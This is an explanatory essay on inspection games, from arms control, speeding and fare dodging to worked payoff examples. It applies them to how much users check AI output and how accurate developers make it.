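# Inspection games and how much people check AI output when developers choose its accuracy

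## What an inspection game is

An inspection game is a mathematical model of two parties. One has a duty and some reason to neglect it, and the other can discover the neglect only by spending resources on a check. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes the usual case, in which an authority verifies that another party keeps to certain legal rules but has too few resources to verify everything. The older literature calls the two parties the inspector and the inspectee. The names "checker" and "producer" are more general. The producer is whoever may break the rule or skimp on quality, and the checker is whoever may check. The skimping rate is the probability that the producer skimps, and the checking rate is the probability that the checker checks.

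The situation is a game in the technical sense because each side's best action depends on what the other side does. A tax office would not audit people it knew to be honest, and few people would cheat if they knew an audit was coming.

### Drivers and police

Speeding is an example of an inspection game. Sutela and Lindström (2024) analyse it in *A game theoretic approach to lowering incentives to violate speed limits*, using payoffs from Elvik's 2015 study of speeding in Norway. The driver has the producer's role, and the police have the checker's. Each side has two actions, so there are four possible outcomes.

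| | Driver speeds | Driver keeps to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Police patrol** | police −10,000; driver −300 | police −10,000; driver −50 |
| **Police do not patrol** | police −20,000; driver +50 | police 0; driver −50 |

A higher number means a better outcome for that player. Only comparisons within one player's numbers matter, so it makes no difference that the police's numbers are much larger than the driver's.

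When there is no patrol, a driver who keeps to the limit gets −50 and could get +50 by speeding, so he speeds. The police now lose 20,000, while a patrol would cost them 10,000, so they send one out. The driver would get −300 if he kept speeding, so he slows down and accepts −50. The police are then spending 10,000 to watch law-abiding traffic, so they call off the patrol, and both sides are back where they began. In each of the four cells, one side can do better by changing its choice.

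This cycle depends on four preferences. The producer prefers to skimp when nobody checks and to behave when somebody does. The checker prefers to check a producer who skimps and to save the expense with one who behaves. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives the same four preferences as the intuitive reason why neither side settles on a fixed action. Without any one of them, the cycle stops. If the fine were smaller than the pleasure of driving fast, drivers would speed past the patrols, and if patrols cost nothing, the police could stay on the road permanently. Anyone applying the model to a new case should therefore first ask whether all four preferences hold there.

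No fixed pair of actions lasts, so each side has to be unpredictable. If police patrolled only on Mondays, drivers would slow down on Mondays and speed the rest of the week. If a driver announced when he would speed, police could patrol then and catch him.

### Equilibrium and indifference

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. None of the four cells in the speeding table is an equilibrium. But John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may choose their actions at random. When they do, the equilibrium is called mixed. Here it is a pair of probabilities, a skimping rate and a checking rate, at which neither side gains by changing its own rate. As Sutela and Lindström point out, an equilibrium is neither good nor bad by definition,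 and in the speeding game it includes a lot of speeding.

The indifference condition determines the two probabilities. If the police patrolled so rarely that drivers did better by speeding, every driver would speed, the police would want to patrol every day, and the low patrol rate could not last. If they patrolled so often that drivers did better by driving slowly, nobody would speed and the patrols would have no purpose. The only patrol rate that can last is the one at which drivers do equally well either way. Likewise, the share of drivers who speed must leave the police doing equally well whether they patrol or stay at the station.

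Using the numbers in the table, suppose the police patrol at random on two days in every seven. A driver who always speeds gains 50 on each of five days and loses 300 on each of two, which comes to −350 over the week, or −50 a day. A driver who never speeds also gets −50 a day. If half of all drivers speed, police who don't patrol lose 20,000 half the time, an average of 10,000, which is the same as they lose by patrolling. In the mixed equilibrium, therefore, the police patrol two days in seven and half of all drivers speed.

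Each side's rate therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. The police's rate of two days in seven comes entirely from the driver's gains and losses, and the drivers' rate of one in two comes entirely from the police's. Most of the surprising results about inspection games come from this dependence, which the general formulas make easier to see.

Few drivers decide at random whether to break a traffic law. Sutela and Lindström concede that a mixed equilibrium is hard to interpret in traffic, and they read its probabilities as the frequencies at which drivers commit violations and police enforce the law. A checking rate can likewise describe one person who checks some outputs and skips others, or a population in which some people always check and the rest never do. The producer faces the same risk in either case.

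Indifference is also an odd motive. A driver who does equally well by speeding and by not speeding has no reason to speed exactly half the time. The rate is stable because the police would respond if drivers departed from it. If many more drivers sped, patrols would become worthwhile, and the police would send more of them. Whether real people reach such a balance is an empirical question.

An early comparison of an inspection game with real data comes from Munich's public transport. Avenhaus recounts that in July 1997 the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. If one inspector covered the whole network, many passengers would ride without paying and the inspector would collect plenty of fines. If every passenger were inspected, all of them would pay and the large staff would collect nothing. Avenhaus solved the game between these extremes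 and found that the network should check just often enough for the expected fine to equal the fare. Munich's figures roughly met that condition. In equilibrium, fines should also cover the cost of the checks, but they covered only about half of it, which means inspectors were catching about half as many fare dodgers as the model requires. Avenhaus suspected that habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors in time, and that the inspectors took too little account of how much passengers differ in when and how often they travel. Under both explanations, the checks were less random than the model assumes, and a checking rate taken from the model is of little use if the producer can predict the checks.

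### From test bans to tax returns

The first serious work on inspection games came out of the Cold War, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of how to verify treaties in the early 1960s. Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015), in *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, credit Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn with introducing these games. Dresher's RAND Corporation memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic tremors under a nuclear test ban. Unlike in ordinary sampling theory, where faults are assumed to occur at random, this inspector faces someone who may tamper with the whole collection being sampled to make detection less likely.

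The smallest version of Dresher's problem has two days, one available visit, and a violator who can see whether the inspector has come. Suppose a caught violator loses as much as a successful one gains. In von Stengel's solution for games of this type, the inspector then visits on the first day with a probability of only one third, because a visit that day leaves the second day unguarded, while a visit held in reserve protects it completely. A violator who strikes on the first day succeeds two times in three and is caught once, for an average gain of one third of the prize. A violator who waits gets the whole prize one time in three, when the second day is unguarded, so the two plans are worth the same, which is the indifference condition again.

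Dresher assumed that whatever one side won, the other lost. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped that assumption. His approach suits most applications better, since a detected violation can be bad for both parties. He also let the inspector announce a randomised plan in advance. Being able to announce a checking rate and be believed is called commitment, and it changes the outcome a good deal. In von Stengel's version, an inspectee facing a committed inspector obeys as long as any inspections remain.

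In *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) divide the arms-control work into periods. Until about 1968, researchers mainly studied a test ban and gave little attention to measurement error. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they turned to accounting for nuclear material and added statistics to their models, because an apparent loss may be a theft or a faulty reading. From 1985, they worked on problems raised by broader agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and by perceived failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea.

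By then the model had spread well beyond treaties. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its use in auditing and accounting, for example in insurance, and in environmental surveillance. Kolokoltsov and Yang list tax inspection from 1984 and quality control in supply chains from 1995. The supply-chain work is the most similar to the AI case, because a supplier who may deliver poor goods and a buyer who may test them have a commercial relationship with no enforcement authority between them. *Multiple agents finitely repeated inspection game with dismissals* (Deutsch and Golany, 2016) studies a repeated game in which employers monitor staff.

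Diplomats have long objected to the model's premise that a state which has ratified a treaty might cheat. Avenhaus replies that showing compliance is an equilibrium requires working out what would follow from a violation. The premise is a claim about incentives, not an accusation, and the same is true of a model in which a company might skimp on quality.

### A given risk or an opponent

In policing, the inspection game competed with an established model. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, founded the economic analysis of crime on the rule that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. The offender weighs the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment, and treats both as fixed. If either rises, offences fall. The state chooses both to minimise the total loss from the harm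 of crime, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them. When offenders are indifferent to risk and punishment is costly to society, the loss is smallest if the state catches very few offenders and punishes them very heavily, because convictions take police and courts.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, argued that this way of reasoning confuses two kinds of uncertainty. The chance of rain does not depend on whether someone without an umbrella decides to stay at home. But a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who have their own aims and respond to what drivers do. Someone who treats the police like the weather commits what Tsebelis calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, named after the castaway who had only nature to contend with.

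The two approaches predict different effects from a heavier penalty. Suppose the loss to a driver caught speeding in the table doubles from 300 to 600. Becker's driver takes the patrol rate as given, so he speeds less because speeding is now a worse bet. In the game, the police respond too. They now need to patrol on only two days in thirteen, down from two in seven, to keep drivers indifferent. Half of the drivers still speed, because the police's own payoffs have not changed. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) argues for this conclusion.

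Some of the evidence fits both accounts. Becker noted that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had severe punishments but a low chance of capture, and he argued that this saved money on police and courts. The same pattern would appear if police made less effort when penalties were harsh. Becker also cited two studies of seven felonies across American states, which found fewer offences where convictions were more likely and where punishments were heavier. The finding about heavier punishments is evidence against Tsebelis, but only moderate evidence, because states differ in many ways besides their penalties.

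The predictions depend heavily on whether enforcement responds to offenders' behaviour. In Becker's model, the state sets a probability of conviction and keeps to it, much like Maschler's inspector, who announces a plan and is believed. Tsebelis's police instead choose how to enforce the law in response to what drivers are doing. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) narrows the gap between these models by showing that a forward-looking inspector facing a population of short-sighted offenders gets the same payoff as one who can commit. A year after Tsebelis's first article, Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) were already debating in *Crime and Punishment* whether a single round between two players is a fair model of crime at all.

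### Developers and users

With AI systems, the developer is the producer and the user is the checker. A developer can spend more or less on making outputs accurate, and a user can accept an answer or spend time and money checking it. Users have less reason to check when answers are seldom wrong, because most checks find nothing, and a developer loses less from the remaining errors when users seldom check. A forecast of checking that treats the error rate as fixed ignores how the developer will respond to users, and a developer who plans around current checking habits ignores how users will respond to changes in accuracy. The question is how much users will check, and how accurate outputs will be, when each side responds to the other.

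## Solving the basic game with numbers

Solving an inspection game means finding its mixed equilibrium. We first write the payoff table and confirm that no fixed pair of actions is stable. We then write an equation for what makes each side indifferent between its actions, and solve the two equations. Finally, we test the corner cases, where one side always does the same thing and the equations no longer apply.

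### The payoff table

The producer saves g on an output by skimping and loses F if the user catches the fault. The user loses k whenever she checks and L whenever she misses a fault. The payoff is zero for a producer who takes care and for a user who gets a good output without checking it. The simplest version assumes that skimping always causes a fault, that care never does, and that a check reveals every fault in time to avoid all of L. A developer who can choose among many error rates needs a fuller model.

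| | Producer skimps | Producer takes care |
|---|---|---|
| **User checks** | user −k; producer g − F | user −k; producer 0 |
| **User does not check** | user −L; producer g | user 0; producer 0 |

Suppose g = 2, F = 8, k = 1 and L = 10, all in dollars per output. A producer who skimps gets 2 if the user does not check and 2 − 8 = −6 if she does. The user loses 1 whenever she checks and 10 whenever she accepts a faulty output.

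F is the whole difference in payoff between getting away with a fault and getting caught. In the speeding table, the driver got +50 for speeding on an empty road and −300 for speeding in front of a patrol, so F was 350, while g was 100, the gap between +50 and −50. A Caltech problem set describes an auditing game in which a taxpayer who gets caught pays the fine and also loses the benefit of cheating. If the benefit is 2 and the fine is 8, F is 10. Someone who used the fine alone as F would predict too much checking.

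Writers also model the checker's payoffs differently. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, reward the inspector for each crime she finds instead of giving her a loss for each one she misses. The equation for the skimping rate has the same form, because it depends only on the difference in the checker's payoff between finding a fault and missing it. But the version with a loss suits users better, because bad output harms them, while the crimes themselves do not harm Rauhut and Junker's inspector.

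### Looking for a stable pair

*Mixing* (Rasmusen, 2006), a set of lecture slides, does the second step quickly by drawing an arrow from each cell of the table to the neighbouring cell that one of the players would prefer. If the arrows run in a circle, no cell is stable.

All four gains from switching are positive in the example, as they would be in the speeding table. The producer gains 2 (g) by skimping when the user doesn't check and 6 (F − g) by taking care when she does. The user saves 9 (L − k) by checking a producer who skimps and 1 (k) by not checking one who takes care. These gains all have to be positive, which means F > g > 0 and L > k > 0. Rauhut and Junker state the same two conditions in their own notation.

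### The two equations

Start with the producer. If the user checks a share c of outputs, a producer who skimps gains g every time and loses F with probability c, which averages g − cF. A careful producer gets 0. The two are equal when

c = g/F.

In the example, the checking rate is 2/8, or 25%.

For the user, suppose the producer skimps with probability s. Not checking costs her sL on average, and checking costs her k. These are equal when

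s = k/L.

The skimping rate is 1/10, or 10%.

We can confirm this with a batch of 100 outputs. A producer who skimps on all of them saves 200 but loses 25 × 8 = 200 on the 25 that the user checks. A user who checks all 100 loses 100, and a user who checks none also loses 100, from the ten faults she receives.

*Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a chapter of Martin Osborne's 2004 game theory textbook, gives a general version of this test. All the actions a player sometimes uses must have the same expected payoff, and no unused action can have a higher one. The test also works when players have more actions, for example if a user who checks can choose between a quick look and a thorough review.

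Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, also interpret both ratios as thresholds, which apply even when the players are not in equilibrium. Inspecting is worthwhile when the crime rate is above the ratio that gives the equilibrium crime rate, and obeying the law is worthwhile when the inspection rate is above the ratio that gives the equilibrium inspection rate. In the example, a user should check if she expects more than 10% of outputs to be faulty, and a producer should take care if it expects users to check more than 25% of them. A single user whose checking has too little effect to influence the producer can use the first rule alone, without game theory.

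Multiplying the two rates shows how often each outcome occurs. The producer takes care and the user doesn't check on 67.5% of outputs, and she checks good work on another 22.5%. She catches a fault on 2.5% and misses one on 7.5%. At these rates, she would do no better by checking more or less. She might still think she checks too much because nine in ten checks find nothing, or too little because she misses three in four faults.

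### Changing one number at a time

| | Checking rate | Skimping rate | Uncaught faults | User's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 25% | 10% | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| F doubles to 16 | 12.5% | 10% | 8.75% | 1.00 |
| g doubles to 4 | 50% | 10% | 5% | 1.00 |
| k halves to 0.50 | 25% | 5% | 3.75% | 0.50 |
| L doubles to 20 | 25% | 5% | 3.75% | 1.00 |

Doubling F halves the checking rate and leaves the skimping rate unchanged, as with the heavier speeding fine. Doubling what the producer saves by skimping doubles the checking rate, again without changing the skimping rate. Halving the cost of a check or doubling the harm from an uncaught fault halves the skimping rate and leaves the checking rate unchanged.

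The table's oddest results are in the column of uncaught faults. Raising the penalty increases uncaught faults, because users check less while producers skimp as often as before. Uncaught faults fall when producers are more tempted to skimp, because users then check more. The user's average cost, which includes both checking and missed faults, stays the same in both cases.

The predicted checking rate is inversely proportional to F, so it is only as precise as the estimate of F. F is often hard to estimate because it may include refunds, lost customers and damage to a reputation. If F is known only to lie between 4 and 16, the predicted checking rate could be anywhere from 50% down to 12.5%, while the predicted skimping rate stays at 10%. One therefore has to know the producer's business to predict how much people check, and the users' business to predict quality.

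### Why each side's payoffs show up on the other side

As with drivers and police, each side's rate is the one that leaves the other side indifferent between its options. The user's own payoffs do not affect the checking rate, because that rate only has to make the producer indifferent.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, call this the "Payoff Irrelevance Proposition": changing one player's payoffs changes only the other player's behaviour. Despite the name, the checker's costs matter, and in the example they alone determine how often the producer skimps. Tsebelis concluded that a government wanting less crime has to change the payoffs of the police.

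Suppose a new tool cuts the cost of a check from 1 to 0.50. Producers still skimp 10% of the time, so a check saves the user 1 on average but costs only 0.50, and users start to check more. Once they check more than a quarter of outputs, skimping loses money, and producers take more care. As faults become rarer, checks become less worthwhile. If the two sides settle down again, they settle at 5% skimping and 25% checking. A survey taken just after the tool came out would show more checking, and one taken much later would show the old amount. It would be wrong to conclude from the later survey that the tool had failed, since faults would have fallen by half.

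Osborne works through a similar trap in a game between a car owner and a mechanic. The mechanic knows whether a problem is major or minor, and can report it honestly or recommend a major repair every time. The owner can accept a recommendation of a major repair or look for another remedy, which costs more than accepting if the mechanic was telling the truth. Suppose the mechanic charges 100 for a major repair, while elsewhere a major problem costs the owner 150 and a minor one 60. Now cars improve, and the share of problems that are major falls from 30% to 20%. In equilibrium, owners accept exactly as often as before, because their acceptance rate depends only on the mechanics' profits. The mechanics, however, become more honest, and with these numbers the honest share rises from 46% to 69%. A partial analysis would predict more refusals because a major diagnosis has become less believable,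 and Osborne calls that analysis misleading.

Rauhut and Junker doubt that people know their opponents' payoffs or can adjust their own behaviour as exactly as the equilibrium requires, and their laboratory subjects did respond to their own penalties. Osborne argues that the theory doesn't require anyone to try to make the other side indifferent, and that people might reach the equilibrium by trial and error. A user who doesn't know g or F can still notice that her checks are no longer worth the effort. The formulas are therefore better suited to predicting people's eventual habits than their early behaviour.

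### What the user pays in the end

In equilibrium, the user does exactly as well as if she checked every output. She is indifferent between checking and not checking, so any mixture of the two has the same expected cost as always checking, which is k per output. In the example, her checks cost 0.25 per output on average and the faults she misses cost 0.75, which add up to k = 1. Rasmusen has the same result for a tax office. Honest taxes are worth 4 to the office and an audit costs C, and its equilibrium payoff is 4 − C, the same as if it audited everybody.

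Users who never check therefore do no worse than users who always do. Being able to check is still worth 9 per output to users, even though no individual check makes them better off on average. If nobody could check, the producer would skimp every time and users would lose 10 on each output. Because they can check, they lose an average of 1.

Similarly, the producer does as well as if it always took care, which is worth 0 in the table, so over time it gains nothing from skimping. The user loses 1 per output, which nobody else gains. Both sides would accept an arrangement in which the producer always took care and the user never checked, but it would not last, because the producer would gain 2 by skimping.

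### Corner cases

The formulas hold only while F > g and L > k. Outside that range they give probabilities above 100%, a sign that one side's best choice no longer depends on what the other does.

If a check costs more than the fault it would prevent, the user never checks and the developer always skimps. With k = 12 and L = 10, the user would rather take the loss than pay to avoid it. The size of F then makes no difference, because nobody catches a fault. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, proves the equivalent for a regulator. When an inspection costs more than the regulator gains by catching even the worst offender, the regulator never inspects, and firms spend nothing on compliance. The same can happen in Osborne's example of car owners and mechanics. If half of all problems are major, an owner who knows that the mechanic always recommends a major repair still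 pays less on average by accepting the advice (100) than by refusing it (105), so she always accepts and the mechanic is never honest.

The other corner case occurs when the penalty is smaller than the gain. Suppose F is 1.50 and g is still 2. The producer gains 0.50 by skimping even if the user catches every fault, so it always skimps. The user still prefers paying 1 to losing 10, so she always checks. Her checks protect her but don't deter the producer. Franckx finds the same pattern in a model with several levels of compliance. When fines are weak, the regulator always inspects, and the firm chooses the level of compliance that minimizes the sum of its spending and its fine. That level may be well below the legal standard.

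Behaviour changes abruptly at these borders. As the cost of a check rises from 1 towards 10, skimping rises from 10% towards 100%, while the checking rate stays at 25%. Once the cost passes 10, checking drops to zero. A steady checking rate is therefore no evidence that checking will remain worthwhile for users. If F falls from 8 towards 2 instead, checking rises from 25% towards 100% while skimping stays at 10%. Once F is below 2, skimping jumps to 100%.

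The claim that penalties have no effect on the producer fails when a change in the penalty causes one of these jumps. Raising F from 1.50 to 3 moves the game out of its corner equilibrium and cuts skimping from 100% to 10%. Raising it again from 3 to 6 leaves skimping at 10% but cuts the checking rate from 67% to 33%. For this reason, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen restrict the proposition to sufficiently small changes in payoffs, and Franckx agrees that large changes in fines can move the players to a different equilibrium. Anyone using either formula should first check how close the case is to a border.

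If care costs the producer nothing extra, it always takes care and users don't need to check. If checks are free, users lose nothing by checking at least a quarter of outputs, and the producer always takes care when they check more than a quarter.

### Fines and bonuses

In the basic game, the producer's loss F benefits nobody. This fits a damaged reputation, but some penalties are paid to the checker, and some checkers pay rewards for good work. Nosenzo and co-authors study both kinds of payment in a game between an employer, who may inspect, and a worker, who may shirk. With the same numbers as before, the worker saves 2 by shirking and loses 8 if the employer finds out. An inspection costs the employer 1, and undetected shirking costs her 10.

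If a worker caught shirking must also pay the employer a fine of 2, the worker risks 10 instead of 8, so the inspection rate falls from 25% to 2/10, or 20%. Catching a shirker now saves the employer a loss of 10 and brings in 2, so inspecting is worthwhile at a lower rate of shirking. Shirking falls from 10% to 1/12, or about 8%. With a fine of f, the inspection rate is g/(F + f) and the shirking rate is k/(L + f), and both fall as f rises.

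The tax office in the Caltech game also keeps the fines it imposes. With a benefit from cheating of 2, a fine of 8 and an audit cost of 1, it audits 20% of taxpayers, and 12.5% of them cheat. Doubling the fine reduces audits to 11% and cheating to about 6%. Whether penalties reduce offending thus depends partly on who receives the fines. Franckx makes this explicit by assuming that the regulator never receives the fines and that its gain from catching an offender does not depend on the fines. Without that assumption, the penalty would affect the regulator's payoffs and therefore how firms behave.

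A fine paid to the checker can also lead her to inspect when she otherwise never would. If an inspection costs 12 and shirking does only 10 in harm, the employer never inspects. A fine of 5 raises her gain from catching a shirker to 15, and she then inspects 2/13 of the time, or about 15%. Effort improves only modestly, since workers still shirk 80% of the time.

Suppose the employer replaces the fine with a bonus of 2 for any worker whom she inspects and finds working. An inspected worker now loses 8 if he is shirking and gains 2 if he is working, a difference of 10, so the inspection rate is 20%, the same as with the fine. But an inspection now costs the employer 1 if it finds shirking and 3 if it finds good work, so more workers have to shirk before inspecting is worthwhile. With a bonus of B, the shirking rate is (k + B)/(L + B), which here is 3/12, or 25%, up from 10%.

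The bonus also raises the employer's average loss from 1 to 2.50 per worker, while the worker gains only 0.40 on average. Workers shirk more because the employer pays the bonus herself and can save the money by not inspecting. If a third party paid it, the employer's own payoffs would not change, so shirking would stay at 10% while inspections fell to 20%.

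## When the standard result fails

In the basic game, a heavier penalty changes how much users check but not how often producers skimp. This result depends on four conditions: neither side can commit in advance, the penalty doesn't affect the user's own payoff, the change in the penalty is small, and one producer meets one user only once. If any of these conditions fails, the formulas can be wrong, sometimes even about the direction of a change.

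### Announcing a checking rate

In the basic game, again with g = 2, F = 8, k = 1 and L = 10, suppose the user announces that she will check 26% of outputs and the producer believes her. Skimping would then earn the producer 2 − 0.26 × 8 = −0.08 per output, so it always takes care. The user loses 0.26 per output to checking and receives no faults. In the mixed equilibrium, she checks 25% of outputs but loses an average of 1 per output because the producer skimps on a tenth of them. Announcing a rate one percentage point higher therefore reduces her average loss by 0.74 per output.

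Any rate above 25% works, so theorists usually treat 25% itself as enough. This is why von Stengel finds that an inspector who can commit, an arrangement called inspector leadership, uses the same randomised schedule as one who cannot. The inspector gains only because the inspectee now always obeys instead of sometimes violating.

The user gains more from being able to commit to a checking rate than from a larger penalty. If she can't commit, doubling F to 16 leaves her average cost at 1. If she can, it halves the rate she has to announce and lowers her cost from about 0.25 to about 0.13. Becker's advice to combine heavy penalties with few checks therefore suits an enforcer who can commit. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen argued that the police can. In their preferred model, as Franckx describes it, the police announce a policy and stick to it even when it is no longer their best response to what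 criminals are doing.

The promise is hard to keep because, once the producer takes care, every check finds nothing and the user could save 0.26 per output by stopping. A producer who expects her to stop will skimp, so she needs something that holds her to the rate, such as a contract or a system that automatically selects outputs for checking. An audit programme for AI systems might do this on behalf of users. The producer also has to know that she will check 26% of outputs, because the rate can't deter skimping if she keeps it private.

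The share of checks that find a fault helps distinguish the mixed equilibrium, where it is 10%, from commitment, where it is close to zero. A manager who sees a long run of clean checks may conclude that checking is a waste of money, when it is actually preventing the faults. The order of moves can also be reversed. If users can see a developer's accuracy before they choose whether to check, the game has a different solution.

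### Patient checkers

A checker may not need to make a formal promise. Andreozzi shows that an inspector facing short-sighted offenders does as well as one who can commit, as long as the inspector cares about what happens later.

Suppose producers respond each day to the previous day's checking rate. A user who checks 26% of outputs every day pays 0.26 per output. If she stops for a day, she pays nothing, because producers are still taking care. The next day they all skimp, and the best she can do is check everything, at a cost of 1 per output. She saves 0.26 on the first day and loses an extra 0.74 on the second. Stopping is worthwhile only if she values a dollar tomorrow at less than about 35 cents today, which few people do.

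The argument depends on producers noticing what the customer does. One customer among a million has no influence on them, so checking today gains her nothing in the future, however patient she is.

### Rewards for finding faults

Rewarding the checker has opposite effects depending on whether she moves first. Suppose a third party pays the user 10 for every fault she finds. If neither side can commit, this doubles her gain from catching a fault from 10 to 20 and cuts skimping from 10% to 5%. But Andreozzi found that when the inspector moves first, stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations.

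*Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) describes a reason for this, which is that enforcers who earn money from the offences they detect know that strong deterrence would reduce their income. Suppose 100 producers each lose 8 if caught skimping, and their savings from skimping are spread evenly between 0 and 8. If the inspector announces that she will check 20% of producers, 80 skimp and she catches 16. If she announces 80%, only 20 skimp and she again catches 16. An outsider who counts detected faults cannot tell the two policies apart, but an inspector who earns a fee for each detected fault prefers the first because it takes a quarter as many checks.

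The same thing can happen to a user who suffers from the faults herself. If she announces a checking rate c to these producers, a share 1 − c of them skimp. With a reward of R per fault found, her average cost is

c + 10(1 − c)² − Rc(1 − c).

The checker's cost depends on how much she checks, the faults she misses and the rewards she earns for finding faults. With no reward, her cost is lowest when she checks 95% of outputs, and 5% of producers skimp. With a reward of 10, she gains from finding faults, so her cost is lowest when she checks only 72.5% of outputs and 27.5% of producers skimp. Before paying checkers for each fault they find, it is therefore worth finding out whether they consider the effect on producers when they choose how much to check.

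### Penalties that affect the checker

Tsebelis's result also assumes that the producer's penalty makes no difference to the checker. The employer and the tax office who kept the fines they imposed were exceptions, and skimping fell as those fines rose. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, model law enforcement with an inspector who keeps the fine from any violator she catches and loses as much as the violator gains if he escapes. Here too, violations fall as the fine rises. They also fall when violations become more profitable, because the inspector then loses more by missing one.

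In a zero-sum game, the inspector gains whatever the inspectee loses, so changing the penalty also changes the inspector's payoff. In von Stengel's formulas for the two-day game with one inspection, if a successful violation is worth 1 and a caught violator loses b, the inspectee violates on the first day with probability 1/(b + 2). Raising b from 1 to 4 halves that probability, from 1/3 to 1/6. Penalties therefore do affect violations in the early arms-control models.

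Linking the user's payoff to the producer's penalty can also make a heavier penalty increase skimping. Suppose every fault the user catches leads to a dispute that costs her a quarter of the producer's penalty, F. When F is 8, the dispute costs her 2, so catching a fault is worth 8 to her instead of 10, and producers skimp 12.5% of the time. Doubling F to 16 raises the cost of the dispute to 4, and skimping rises to about 17%. When inspectors take bribes, a heavier official penalty lets them demand more, which makes them keener to inspect and so reduces violations. A crackdown on bribery takes that income away, and violations may rise.

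Kolokoltsov and colleagues also allow for inspections that miss some violations. The share of faults that a check reveals is the detection share, d. In the basic game it changes the two formulas to

c = g/(dF), s = k/(dL).

If checks find only half of all faults, the checking rate doubles to 50% and the skimping rate doubles to 20%. If they find fewer than a quarter, the producer gains by skimping even when the user checks every output, so it always skimps. If they find fewer than a tenth, checking is no longer worthwhile, so the user stops. Frequent checking alongside poor quality may mean that the checks miss many faults, in which case more checking won't help.

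### Large changes and finer choices

A large change in a penalty can move the game to a corner equilibrium or from one mixed equilibrium to another. The second shift can occur in Franckx's model because the producer can choose among several levels of compliance.

Suppose full care costs the producer 2, half care costs 1 and no care costs nothing. A check costs the user 1. It saves her 4 if the producer took half care and 10 if it took none. The penalty for no care is 8.

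If the penalty for half care is 3, producers mix full care with half care. The user checks a third of outputs, and a quarter of all outputs have received only half care. Raising the penalty to 3.90 cuts the user's checking rate to 26% and leaves the producers' behaviour unchanged, as in the basic game. But once the penalty passes 4, half care is no longer worth the risk, so producers mix full care with no care. The user then checks 25% of outputs, and 10% of outputs have received no care.

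The new penalty reduces the violation rate from 25% to 10% but not the average harm in an unchecked output, because the harm per violation rises from 4 to 10, and 25% × 4 and 10% × 10 both equal 1. The average harm must equal the cost of a check, or the user would not be indifferent between checking and not checking. In Franckx's model, the penalties determine which kinds of violation occur, and the inspector's own costs and benefits determine how often. Nobody complies with certainty in a mixed equilibrium, however heavy the fines are.

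Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also objected that the result depends on all-or-nothing choices. They compared the criminal to a shopper who can buy either 50 apples or none. A modest price cut may not change what he does, although he would have bought two or three if the shop sold apples singly. When criminals and police can both vary their effort smoothly, each settles on a definite level instead of randomising, and penalties affect crime again.

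Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, answered with two richer models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one with more strategies to choose from. In both, penalties still changed what the police did but did not change the amount of crime. According to Franckx, Tsebelis attributed the disagreement to the non-linear payoffs that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen used.

Extra options do not overturn the result by themselves. The effect on the skimping rate depends on whether each additional check takes more effort than the last, for instance because the user gets tired or has already done the easy ones. If it does, a heavier penalty still reduces checking, but the remaining checks are the easy ones. These are worthwhile even when faults are rarer, so skimping falls too.

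### More rounds and more players

In the exchange between Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, Bianco argued that the game should have many rounds instead of one. Spengler (2012), in *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game*, summarises the critics as claiming that repetition or additional players might change the result. Tsebelis (1993) replied by showing that the result can hold under uncertainty and with extra strategies, but that does not refute either objection.

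When orders repeat, a producer has future business to lose even if nobody checks. Suppose it earns 0.50 per order, faults eventually come to light through the damage they do, and a customer who suffers one leaves for good. Skimping gains the producer 2 once but costs it 0.50 on each later order, so it takes care as long as it expects more than four further orders. This protection disappears near a known end to the relationship, because the last order has no later business at stake. Good quality with very little checking is a sign of such a relationship, since the one-round model produces that combination only when F is very large and k/L is very small.

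Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in another article called *Crime and Punishment*, set out general conditions for Tsebelis's result with more than two players. Whether a player's payoffs affect that player's own behaviour depends on how the player is linked to the others, including those in a similar position. This is probably because each indifference condition contains only one unknown in a two-player game, the other player's rate, but can contain two in a three-player game. A change in one player's payoffs then changes which combinations of the other two players' rates keep that player indifferent, and the player's own rate may have to change to keep the other two indifferent.

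Spengler's corruption game has three players. A briber decides whether to pay an official, the official decides whether to do the favour in return, and an inspector decides whether to inspect. Suppose the law increases the penalty on bribers. The inspection rate stays the same, rather than falling as one would expect, because it has to keep the official indifferent. Bribery can become attractive enough again only if bribers have a better chance of getting the favour, so officials deliver more often. The inspector gains more from catching completed deals, so a lower rate of bribery is enough to keep her inspecting. The new equilibrium has fewer bribes but more completed deals.

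A heavier penalty on officials who return the favour has the opposite effect. Inspections and favours become rarer, bribes become more common, and fewer deals go through. Spengler also recovers Tsebelis's result as a special case, in which the official always returns the favour and so has no decision to make. A penalty can therefore work or backfire depending on which of the two partners in the offence it falls on.

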